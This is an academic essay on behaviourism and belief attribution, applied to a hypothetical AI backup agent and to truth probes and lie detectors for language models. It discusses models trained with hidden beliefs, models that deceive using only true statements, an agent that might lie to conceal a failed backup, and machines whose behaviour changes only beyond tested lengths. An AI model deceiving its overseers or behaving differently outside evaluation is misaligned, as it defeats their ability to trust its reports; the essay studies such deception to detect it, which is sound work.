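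Curry defends Ryle by distinguishing two kinds of causation. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. One event produces another if the first brings about the second, for instance through some mechanism. Curry's example is his niece, who freely confesses a wrongdoing to her mother. She would not have confessed if she had not believed that her mother loves her unconditionally. This explains the confession without claiming that the belief is part of the mechanism that produced her words. Ryle could accept that actions depend on beliefs in this sense. Davidson himself conceded that beliefs are dispositions, not events, and so cannot strictly produce anything. He thought that citing a belief explains an action by indicating some associated event, such as noticing or remembering something.

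Curry also argues that psychologists have no empirical evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as causes that produce behaviour, although many psychologists assume they do and cite Davidson in support. This argument is about what people mean by "believe", so it leaves open whether any inner states produce behaviour, and Curry accepts that scientists may look for them.

An engineer can often tell which of the two reasons the agent acted on by testing what its behaviour depends on. The engineer can delete the instruction about duplicates and run the agent again from the same point. If the second copies disappear, the agent was making them because of the instruction. If they continue until the engineer supplies proof that the first copy matches the originals, the agent was making them because of doubt. But each reason might be sufficient on its own. The second copies would then continue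 if the engineer removed only one, so they would not depend on either reason individually. A follower of Ryle could say that the agent acts for both reasons, or that there is no fact about which one moved it on a particular run. Davidson's argument implies that anyone who insists only one was at work has to look for the process that produced the command.

### Belief and desire in a circle

Ryle's account of vanity has another difficulty. He wrote that a vain man does whatever he *thinks* will bring him admiration and envy. Vain people with different beliefs will therefore behave differently, so a behavioural definition of vanity has to mention belief. This is Chisholm's point about beliefs and goals applied to definitions. Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised the problem in 1957, and many philosophers regard it as the most serious objection to logical behaviourism.

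Markus Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, shows how defining belief by dispositions becomes circular. We might first say that someone believes a statement if he would assert it when asked. But he may want to keep his opinion secret. If we add "unless he wants to hide it", the definition of belief mentions a desire. We could define that desire by what he is disposed to do, but what he is disposed to do depends on what he believes will satisfy it.

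Schlosser thinks an account of belief that leaves out desire is incomplete, because it is part of the nature of belief that someone who wants to hide a belief will not express it. Schlosser therefore thinks it is beside the point that the disposition to speak may still be there when a person keeps quiet, just as a glass in a protective coating is still fragile.

A better reply is to define the attitudes together. The philosopher David Lewis showed how to do this in 1972 with a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey. We first write down how the attitudes relate to inputs, behaviour and one another, and then replace each mental term with a variable. A very small theory of the backup agent might state that there are two states, x and y, such that:

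- a record of a successful copy tends to cause x;
- an instruction to keep the files safe tends to cause y;
- x and y together tend to cause the agent to delete the originals without copying them again;
- y without x tends to cause the agent to make another copy.

If R(x, y) stands for these four conditions, the definition is:

the agent believes that the backup is complete if and only if ∃x∃y (R(x, y) and the agent is in x)

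The symbol ∃ means "there is". The right-hand side no longer contains the words "believes" and "wants", so the definition is no longer circular. Similarly, two equations can together fix two unknowns even if neither could alone. In practice, four conditions are far too few. State x might equally be a belief that company rules permit deletion, if the rules require a record of a successful copy. Further conditions would exclude this alternative, though nothing guarantees that only one set of attitudes will fit.

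Philosophers had generally assumed that only functionalists could use this method. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states, and x and y look like internal states. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the method too if they accept that dispositions have causal bases. A glass is brittle because of its molecular structure, and x and y could likewise stand for whatever in the agent underlies its dispositions. Functionalists would still differ from behaviourists in allowing these internal states to represent things.

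This reply removes the circularity, but Ryle would have found it hard to accept because it brings inner causes back into the meaning of "belief". Moderate behaviourists can easily accept it or do without it, since they are looking for evidence rather than a definition. They can compare whole sets of beliefs and goals with many actions and keep the sets that fit.

### Inner speech and unplanned goals

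Schlosser defends behaviourism against the charge of circularity but rejects it for two other reasons. One is that people talk to themselves and form mental images. When a woman silently recalls what she did yesterday, words and pictures occur to her. These are events, so they cannot be dispositions, which a person can have while nothing is happening. They might be manifestations of dispositions, as breaking is a manifestation of brittleness, but a behaviourist who recognises only dispositions and outward behaviour cannot say what kind of manifestation they are. Schlosser thinks they are mental representations.

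Ryle did not claim that beliefs show only in outward behaviour, though the objection is a good one against that claim. He thought that people can exercise a disposition in silent words as well as spoken ones. But he said little about what silent words are. According to Ryle, the boy who does sums in his head merely imagines saying and hearing the numbers, and an imagined shriek is neither a shriek nor a whisper. This may be right, but it does not explain what happens in the boy when he imagines something.

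Schlosser's other reason concerns goals that are still vague. A man may intend to move to another town before he has any idea how to do it. No particular type of behaviour corresponds to this intention, and he has no beliefs yet about the means that would link it to particular actions. Schlosser concludes that the man must have an inner representation of the outcome. Ryle's followers could answer that even a man without a plan is disposed to turn down a ten-year lease or take an interest in job advertisements from elsewhere.

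But these dispositions seem to have nothing in common except that they suit someone who intends to move. Ryle said something similar about the skater's warnings, shudders and detours, which "hang together on a common propositional hook". The description of each includes the phrase "thin ice". An observer therefore has to understand the content of a belief to know which actions belong on the list, so Chomsky's objection to Skinner's stimuli applies here too. This is a serious problem for defining belief by physical movements alone, but it matters less to an observer who already understands the sentence "the backup is complete" and wants to know whether the agent believes it.

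### Superficialism and in-between belief

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a descendant of Ryle's account that explicitly includes inner experience. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on deeper facts about how the believer works inside. Philosophers can draw the surface in different places, and for a strict behaviourist it consists of actual and possible outward behaviour. On this strict version, an entity made of solid balsa wood would share a person's beliefs if it would always behave as that person does, though no such entity is physically possible.

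Schwitzgebel's surface also contains dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, and to enter other cognitive states, such as a new belief that follows from the old one. It excludes brain states and low-level architecture. He thinks Ramsey's method could in principle eliminate the cognitive terms and leave only behaviour and experience. In an earlier blog post, *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), he wrote that to believe something is to match a "dispositional stereotype" to an appropriate degree. Because the stereotype includes experience, a pretender who only behaves like a believer does not fully match it.

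Ryle compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in the brain produces these dispositions, but a creature with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel's practical argument begins with two friends, Trina and Jordan, who are both disposed to act and feel as if plaid dungarees are hideous. If Jordan worked very differently inside, and we therefore reserved the word "belief" for Trina, we would soon want another word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than "belief", because we could use it to decide which birthday presents to avoid and apply it to new acquaintances without examining their brains. Schwitzgebel concludes that these shared dispositions are what "belief" meant, or should have meant, all along. Some philosophers object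 that a scientific account of belief must describe the underlying architecture. He replies that such an account would cover only human or mammalian belief, and would rule out machines and aliens merely for being built differently.

The argument shows that a superficial concept of belief is useful, but a deeper one may be useful too. An engineer might want to know whether an agent's dispositions will persist through another round of training, which could depend on what underlies them. Schwitzgebel grants that architecture matters to the extent that it supports the dispositions we care about.

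A person can also fit a stereotype only in part. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel calls a case "in-between" when it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that he lacks it. His example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if his own were superior. On a rival view that Schwitzgebel calls intellectualist, sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he argues that one must also "walk the walk", because this view directs attention to what matters most about people's beliefs.

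In-between belief differs from an observer's uncertainty. Suppose the agent reports in all of a thousand runs that the backup is complete, but makes a second copy in 940 of them. The administrator has plenty of evidence about what the agent does, but may still have no good reason to say either that it believes the backup is complete or that it does not. More such runs would not change this, because the agent's dispositions are themselves mixed.

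But a departure from the stereotype makes a case in-between only if the person's other attitudes don't explain it. Someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to do this as part of the belief. If the agent makes a second copy only because of the rule about duplicates, it may fully believe that the first was complete. If it expects the first copy to have failed and wants to conceal this, its message is a lie, and it lacks the belief altogether. The administrator should therefore test these explanations before calling the case in-between.

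### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that a system with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer, because it would lack a large part of the stereotype. He expects researchers to go on disagreeing for a long time about whether any machine is conscious. To avoid waiting for an answer, he introduces "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk, which requires the right behavioural dispositions and cognitive dispositions definable through behaviour, but no experience. A language model might have the belief* that a statement is true if it meets these conditions:

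- It consistently gives the statement, or something similar, when a user asks about it directly.
- It often does so when the statement is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the statement or its obvious consequences, and rarely professes ignorance of them.
- If the statement and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further one that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly gives the further statement or enters a state that makes this easier later.
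- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence counts against the statement.

The conditions are deliberately vague and mention the model's other beliefs, so an observer again has to assess a whole set of attitudes together. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, with atomic number 27. A few lines later it gave iron the number 26 and cobalt 27, and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel judged that the models of the time did not generally meet the conditions, but probably did for widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced both, so these failures are poor evidence about current systems, though the conditions can still be used to test them.

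Schwitzgebel thinks it will be practically unavoidable to talk about robots as having beliefs. Suppose someone secretly moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot returns, goes to the old drawer, reports that the pills should be there and asks whether anyone has moved them. People will naturally explain this by saying that the robot believes the pills are still in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects them to drop the asterisk, until the ordinary word "belief" no longer implies consciousness.

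Whether the backup agent has the belief* that its backup is complete depends on which of its outputs one counts. If it always tells people that the backup is complete and never contradicts itself, its messages may meet the conditions for that belief*. But its commands are outputs too, and an unexplained second copy doesn't fit the belief*. Schwitzgebel recommends accepting an attribution if it is good enough for the purpose at hand. Saying that the agent believes* the backup is complete is good enough for predicting what it will tell a colleague, but would mislead an administrator who wants to predict whether it will copy the files again.

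## Uttal's case that mental processes cannot be accessed

On Schwitzgebel's account, a person's dispositions are the belief, so an observer has little to discover behind them. The American psychologist William Uttal (1931–2017) took nearly the opposite view. He held that the brain carries out real mental processes behind behaviour, but that psychologists have almost no way of finding out what they are. Uttal knew the brain sciences well, having studied physics and biophysics as well as psychology. His first book, published in 1973, was about how the nervous system encodes sensation.

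### The question of accessibility

In *The War Between Mentalism and Behaviorism*, Uttal (2000) argued that mental processes are, with few exceptions, inaccessible, meaning that neither verbal reports nor experiments can reveal them. He thought accessibility was the main issue dividing behaviourists from cognitive psychologists, who try to analyse the mind into components such as memory and attention. If nobody can access these components, the analysis has no basis. Uttal thought most objections to behaviourism were humanistic rather than scientific, and defended it as the best psychologists can do when they cannot measure mental processes themselves.

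Verbal reports were easier for Uttal to dismiss than experiments, since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often misstate the causes of their own behaviour. In an earlier book on vision, *Toward A New Behaviorism* (1997, often dated 1998), he had argued that neither cognitive mechanisms, formal models nor networks of neurons had explained perception in the way many scientists supposed.

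Uttal wanted psychologists to measure behaviour and build mathematical models of it, but to treat the models only as descriptions. He called this "psychophysical behaviorism", after psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements vary with physical stimuli. Under Weber's law, a classic result in that field, the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount. If someone holding 100 grams can just notice an extra 2 grams, at 500 grams they will need an extra 10. The law predicts what people will report whether the limit lies in the skin, the muscles or the brain.

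An engineer could study the backup agent in the same way, by adding warnings to the log of the first copy and counting how often the agent makes a second one. Suppose it does so in 5 per cent of runs with no warnings, 50 per cent with two and 95 per cent with four. If p is the probability of a second copy and w is the number of warnings, this equation fits all three results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.47 × (w − 2)

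With three warnings the right-hand side is 1.47, which gives a probability of about 81 per cent. The engineer can test that prediction without deciding whether the agent has doubts. If she calls the right-hand side "doubt", it is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense. Under Uttal's rule, she may not then look for a quantity of doubt inside the machine.

Quine called his own position "moderate behaviorism", but Uttal does not appear to have used that name for his, and it would fit him poorly. In a review of Uttal's later book *The Immeasurable Mind* (2007), the philosopher John Mullen (2008) reports that Uttal wanted psychologists to avoid words such as "belief" and "expectation" altogether, rather than anchor them in observations as Tolman and Hull had tried to do. A moderate behaviourist permits an attribution that the public evidence supports, so on this reading Uttal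 was considerably stricter. His arguments still matter to moderate behaviourists because, if he was right, the evidence will hardly ever support an attribution.

### Two programs with the same answers

Someone who knows everything that goes into a system and everything that comes out may still be unable to tell how it works. Suppose a server holds three files, A, B and C, and a program tracks their backup. It receives one signal for each file, when the copy finishes, and a user can ask at any time whether the backup is complete. The program could store the number 3, subtract 1 at each signal, and answer "yes" once the number is 0. It could instead store the name of each copied file and, when a user asks, check that every name on the original list has been stored.

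| Event | Number in the counting program | Names in the listing program | Answer from either program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | none | No |
| Copy of A finishes | 2 | A | No |
| Copy of C finishes | 1 | A, C | No |
| Copy of B finishes | 0 | A, C, B | Yes |

Both programs give the same answers for every possible order of events, so no series of questions could show which one is running. Yet they differ in a way that matters to a representationalist. The counting program has an internal number that stands for how many files are missing, while the listing program has no such number and does not compute whether any are missing until a user asks.

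Timing the answers would not establish which program produced them. The listing program has more to do when the list is long, and cognitive psychologists use reaction times to detect such differences. But response time is another output, and a programmer could add a delay to the counting program so that it takes just as long.

The argument is sound, but it shows less than Uttal needed. Many mechanisms fit the answers in the table, but many others do not. Any program that gives these answers must distinguish at least four situations (three, two, one or no files missing), because each calls for a different response to the copies still to come. A program with only three internal states would eventually get an answer wrong. Behaviour can therefore show how much a system must keep track of, even when it cannot show how the system does it.

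### Moore's theorem

The example of the two programs assumes an observer who has seen every possible input and output. Real observers eventually stop testing, and Uttal drew on a theorem about what they can then conclude. The mathematician Edward Moore (not the Moore who wrote on Tolman and Skinner) published the theorem in 1956 in a paper on "sequential machines", which have a finite number of internal states and change state as they receive inputs.

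If an observer presses a button on a sealed device 100 times and its display shows 0 each time, the device may always show 0, or it may count the presses and show 1 from press 101 onwards. Moore proved that for any machine tested in a finite experiment, there is another that would have given exactly the same results but would behave differently in some further test. This second machine can be made by adding a counter to the first and setting it to the length of the longest test. The second machine behaves like the first until the counter is full, and then gives a different output.

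Testing many copies of the machine, or restarting it, doesn't solve the problem, because the counter can be set to change the machine's behaviour only after more steps than the longest single run. Suppose the backup agent stops making second copies once it has cleared 100 servers in one session. An engineer who runs a thousand sessions but ends each at the fiftieth server will never see the change.

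Moore's theorem and the example of the two programs support different conclusions. The counting and listing programs always give the same answers, so someone who only wants to predict the answers can ignore the difference between them. The two devices give different outputs at press 101, so an observer who can't tell them apart can't predict that output either. A behaviourist who summarises the 100 presses as "the output is always 0" has gone beyond the evidence as much as someone who guesses at the wiring, and so has the engineer who expects her equation for second copies to hold next month. Moore's theorem therefore gives Uttal no reason to prefer models of behaviour to hypotheses about mechanism. It may even favour the hypotheses, since someone who opened the device and found no counter would have a reason, which the presses alone could not provide, to expect another 0.

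A limit on the device's size would also help. Suppose the observer knows the device has at most 100 internal states. If it shows 0 for 100 presses in a row, it will always show 0. Either it was in a different state at each press, so all its states produce a 0, or it returned to an earlier state and is repeating a loop of zeros. The observer can rule out the device that changes at press 101, because that device needs 101 states, one for each number of previous presses from 0 to 100.

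A limit of this sort exists for a language model, but it is too large to be useful. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts of just ten tokens. Chance adds a further difficulty. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, quotes Moore as saying that his machines are strictly deterministic and that he would not try to extend his approach to probabilistic ones. One can build a rival to a language model in much the same way, by keeping its probabilities unchanged up to the length of the longest test and changing them after that. But an observer who samples text may also miss something that was possible all along. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each run of deleting the originals without any copy, the probability that this never happens in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

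Another theorem in Moore's paper concerns a machine whose design the experimenter already knows. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains that for some machines no experiment can establish which state they started in, although a suitable experiment can tell any two of the states apart. It likens this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Suppose a machine starts in state P, Q or R, and has a red and a blue button. The red button sends P and R to the same state, so pressing it makes those two impossible to tell apart. The blue button does the same to P and Q. If the machine started in P, pressing either button destroys some of the information needed to prove it. Psychologists face this problem whenever a test changes the person who takes it. An engineer with a saved copy of the agent's context can avoid it by running one test, restoring the saved copy and then running the other.

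### Components and neurons

Cognitive psychologists try to isolate the mental steps between input and output. The oldest method for doing so is subtraction, which the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced in 1868. Suppose someone takes 200 milliseconds to press a key when a light comes on, and 280 when there are two lights, each with its own key. Under Donders's method, the extra 80 milliseconds are the time it takes to choose. This works only if adding the choice leaves the other steps unchanged. If people also prepare their movements more cautiously when there are two keys, the 80 milliseconds include that extra preparation as well as the choice.

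Many studies that use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, rely on a similar comparison. Researchers scan people during two tasks that supposedly differ in one mental operation, and assign that operation to the regions that are more active during the task that includes it. In 2004 Uttal argued that the search for such regions was misconceived for high-level cognitive functions, because psychologists had not defined the supposed components clearly enough for anyone to locate them. He also pointed out that brains and psychological processes are nonlinear, so the effect of two changes together may not equal the sum of their separate effects, which makes it unreliable to subtract the activity in one task from the activity in the other.

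Uttal's worry about definitions also applies to software agents. An administrator can divide a backup into checking the files, deciding what to do and copying, but these are parts of the task, and a model that performs the backup may not have a separate part for each.

In *A Reply to Uttal (2004)*, Mobbs and Hall agree with many of Uttal's cautions, but they think the method of fMRI is sound and the problem lies in applying it to the more intangible cognitive phenomena. They therefore concede much of what Uttal said about high-level functions such as reasoning, while still allowing researchers to use scanners on functions they can define better.

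The argument from inputs and outputs applies only to a system whose insides cannot be examined. Anyone who could read the backup program's code would see whether it counts or keeps a list. To conclude that mental processes are inaccessible, Uttal therefore also had to show that examining the brain would not reveal them. His case against neuroscience relied on empirical claims about how complicated the brain is and how little neuroscience's instruments can resolve. Better instruments or theories could weaken those claims, but not Moore's theorem.

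### Replies from physics and behaviour analysis

Other sciences routinely infer causes that nobody can observe directly. Uttal acknowledged that quarks and other particles are just as invisible as mental states. Mullen objects that Uttal neither criticised physicists for positing quarks nor explained why such inferences succeed in physics but must fail in psychology, and calls this "a gaping hole in his overall argument". Mullen adds that pain is in one respect more accessible than a quark, since at least one person experiences it.

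Uttal's defenders could answer that physicists have better evidence than psychologists do. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Scientists had derived these estimates from phenomena as different as the jittering of tiny particles in water and the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been very unlikely if molecules did not exist. Psychologists can seldom point to such agreement about a mental process. But this answer makes access to mental processes a matter of degree rather than principle. It implies that psychologists need more independent lines of evidence, which a moderate behaviourist would also ask for.

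Burgos and Killeen (2019), in *Suing for Peace in the War Against Mentalism*, reply to behaviourists more generally. They define mentalism as the view that the mind is internal and causes behaviour, and they consider three standard objections to it. One is that mentalism implies a non-physical mind, to which they answer that an internal cause of behaviour would have to be material. Another is that mentalism is impractical, but they answer that nobody has shown it to be less practical than the alternative.

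Burgos and Killeen's answer to the remaining objection, that science cannot study what is unobservable, bears most directly on accessibility. They argue that the line between observable and unobservable is too problematic to support a ban, and that behaviourists themselves draw it inconsistently. Some behaviourists accept behaviour that no one else can observe as a cause of other behaviour. If a psychologist may mention a sum that a boy does in his head, as in Skinner's example of silent arithmetic, she needs a reason other than privacy for refusing to mention his belief about the answer.

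Burgos and Killeen's argument is a strong reply to anyone who excludes mental states simply because they are unobservable. It is weaker against Uttal's example of inputs and outputs, which doesn't depend on where the line between observable and unobservable falls. A user still couldn't tell apart the programs that count and list, even if philosophers abandoned the word "unobservable". The argument is a reason to drop a general ban on attributing mental states, but a psychologist who attributes a particular belief still has to show that the evidence favours it over the alternatives.

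Uttal also argued that mental states cannot be measured. He required any measurable quantity to be transitive, as weight is. If A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, then A is heavier than C. Preferences sometimes break this rule, as when someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Mullen replies that a theory can be restricted to preferences that do form an order, or can use a more refined scale, such as the psychologist Duncan Luce's, which allows for differences too small to notice. A man may be indifferent between coffee with 10 grains of sugar and coffee with 20, and between 20 and 30, but still prefer 30 to 10. Luce's scale handles this case but not a circle of definite preferences. It would be odd to blame the measurement for such a circle, because the person may have no settled ranking of the three drinks, and his choices are good evidence that he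 doesn't.

Uttal's new behaviourism drew less discussion than his criticisms, perhaps because he said less about it. According to Metapsychology's review of *The New Phrenology*, his 2001 book against locating mental functions in the brain, his new behaviourism emerges mainly through his attacks on cognitive psychologists.

### Which premises are about brains

Moore's theorem and the example of the two programs apply equally to ticket machines and language models, because neither depends on anything special about brains. The difficulty of dividing a system into components also applies to language models, at least in part, because they too are nonlinear and their supposed components are usually named after tasks that people perform.

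Other premises of Uttal's argument concern the difficulty of studying living brains. A scanner records blood oxygen, which lags behind the activity of neurons by seconds, and it combines the signals of many thousands of cells. Brains also vary from person to person, so researchers often average over many of them and may get a pattern that matches no individual brain. Engineers who have a language model's weights can record its activations without either difficulty. Whether those records refute Uttal's argument depends on whether anyone can establish what the activations represent.

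Most people who talk to a language model have no access to its weights or activations. The administrator who reads "The backup is complete" is in much the same position that Uttal thought psychologists were in, even if the company that runs the model is not.

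## Whether a model's activations count as public evidence

The company that runs the backup agent's model can record every activation behind the message "The backup is complete." Early behaviourists had nothing like this record. Behaviour was almost the only evidence about a mind that several people could check, so they rarely had to say whether they valued it for being behaviour or for being public. The two can differ for language models. Evidence is behavioural if it is something a system outputs or does, and public if several observers can check it. The agent's messages and commands are both behavioural and public. Its activations are not behaviour, but anyone who has the weights and the text can inspect them.

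### Who can see the activations

Activations are easier to reproduce than introspective reports were. If two laboratories run the same weights on the same text, they get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. They can exchange the records, and a third laboratory can repeat the calculation years later. If the results differ by more than rounding, engineers can look for a fault in the software or hardware instead of blaming an observer's introspection.

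Only people with the weights can do this, however. Some developers publish their models' weights, but when others keep them secret, outsiders see only the text. A closed model's activations are still not private in the way that a toothache is, because a second observer could read them if the developer allowed it. But a moderate behaviourist needs evidence that other people can actually check. If a developer announces that its agent believed the backup was complete but won't release the records, outsiders can't verify the claim. In a case study of lie detection in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the auditor trains a classifier to recognise lies, and the auditor's level of access determines how much of each response the classifier receives.

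### Privacy and irrelevance

Methodological behaviourists excluded mental events because only one person can observe them. More than one person can observe a model's activations, so anyone who relies on that reason must admit activations as data. Admitting them doesn't commit a behaviourist to attributing beliefs to the model. The record contains only numbers, and the claim that some of them represent the backup as complete is a hypothesis. A belief inferred from the activations is what MacCorquodale and Meehl call a hypothetical construct.

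Skinner objected that inner events are irrelevant, and making them public doesn't answer that objection. Since the weights and the text determine the activations, a follower of Skinner could explain the agent's message by the agent's training and prompt alone.

But Skinner's argument is weaker when an observer can measure the inner state and doesn't know the history. For example, a company that downloads a model can record its activations but may never see most of the training text. The activations are relevant to the company if they help it predict something that it couldn't predict from the prompt and the model's earlier outputs. Truth probes are the best-known attempt to extract a useful measurement from activations.

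### How engineers train a truth probe

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether some property is present. To train one for truth, an engineer collects statements she can confidently label, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). She runs each statement through the model and copies the activations for its last word at one layer, one stage in the model's series of calculations. She chooses the last word because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations for "Tripoli" cannot reflect anything after it. The probe receives these activations without the text of the statement.

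The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and convert it into a number between 0 and 1. If there were only two activations, h₁ and h₂, the calculation might be:

s = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If the statement about Tripoli produces the activations (2, 1), then s is 2 and p is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If the statement about Rome produces (0, 1), then s is −2 and p is about 0.12. The engineer trains the probe by adjusting the three constants in the first equation until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and some probes are small neural networks. She then tests the probe on statements she left out of the training, preferably about a different subject.

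Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried this in 2023 with 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained their probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with fairly good results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, and got similar results. Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

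They then tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy on negated scientific facts fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing, since about half the statements were true. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts in their positive form, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated scientific facts correctly. A probe that measured what the model took to be true should have done better, unless the model itself understood negation very poorly.

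Levinstein and Herrmann think that adding more negations to the training set would help with negation but leave a more general problem. Engineers can train a probe only on statements they know to be true or false, and most of the true ones also have other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would do well in training and testing. It would go wrong on the questions for which people most want a probe, where the answer is disputed or common opinion is mistaken.

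### Probes without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid labels in 2022. They gave the probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trained it to assign them probabilities that a coherent believer could have. If p₁ is the probe's output for the statement and p₂ its output for the negation, training minimises:

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything, because that would add a penalty of 0.25 for each pair. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the statement is true.

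Because of this omission, a probe could do well just by detecting the word "not". If it output 0.99 for every statement without the word and 0.01 for every statement with it, its penalty would be only 0.0001 for each pair. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes did almost exactly this at two of the three layers they tested, with average outputs of 0.97 to 0.99 for the plain statements and 0.01 to 0.04 for the negated ones. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, although they had adjusted the activations, as Burns and colleagues recommended, to hide which statements contained a negation. Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracies above 80 per cent, mostly with longer and more structured pairs.

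Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better adjustment might remove the clue, but coherence would still not distinguish truth from other properties. The probability that a statement has a property and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1 for any property, such as being both true and commonly believed.

### Truth directions and later tests

Later researchers looked for a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. In our example with two activations, this would be a line across a graph, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported such directions in 2023. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that the direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

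Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They concluded that models have two truth directions, according to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026). One separates true from false statements in general, while the other is sensitive to polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). The table shows a simplified version, with +1 and −1 for opposite ends of each direction.

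| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements could use either column, because the columns are identical for affirmative statements. If it used the polarity-sensitive column, it would misclassify both negated statements, which would explain how a probe can do worse than chance on negations. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier designed with this in mind was 94 per cent accurate at distinguishing simple true and false statements and 95 per cent accurate at detecting more complex lies.

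These figures show that the most embarrassing failure was fixed, but later tests have been harder. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were activation probes, one used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and one was a judge that read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

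Cooney also built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a problem researchers want to study, in this case hidden beliefs that contradicted what the models said. All the detectors that used activations or probabilities did much worse on these models. The judge that read the chain of thought still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies. But it had an advantage, because Cooney had selected models whose hidden beliefs could be read in their chains of thought. Cooney concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

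Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. If the backup agent used a true report to keep the administrator from looking further, a probe that correctly classified the report as true would give no warning.

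### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on the earlier failures to propose four standards a representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right, but only on subjects where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. Beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks, and false beliefs would rarely do so. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would likewise start with subjects on which the speaker is likely to be right, such as whether it is raining, rather than with monetary policy.

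Coherence means that a probe's readings fit together. If the probe gives 0.9 for "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should give about the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and about 0.1 for the negation. The probe should also work for combinations of statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects. A probe that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for every subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but engineers couldn't use a probe to read them on a subject they had not already studied. The different directions that Marks and Tegmark found are weak evidence that models don't meet this requirement.

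Use means that the model relies on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output. Levinstein and Herrmann had explained the need for this with a story about an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but the shares he buys show that he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe might calculate the truth of a statement from activations that the model uses for something else.

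An observer can test accuracy by comparing the readings with the world, and coherence by comparing them with one another. Only the standard of use requires looking at what the model does. It is also the hardest to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two will produce very different text.

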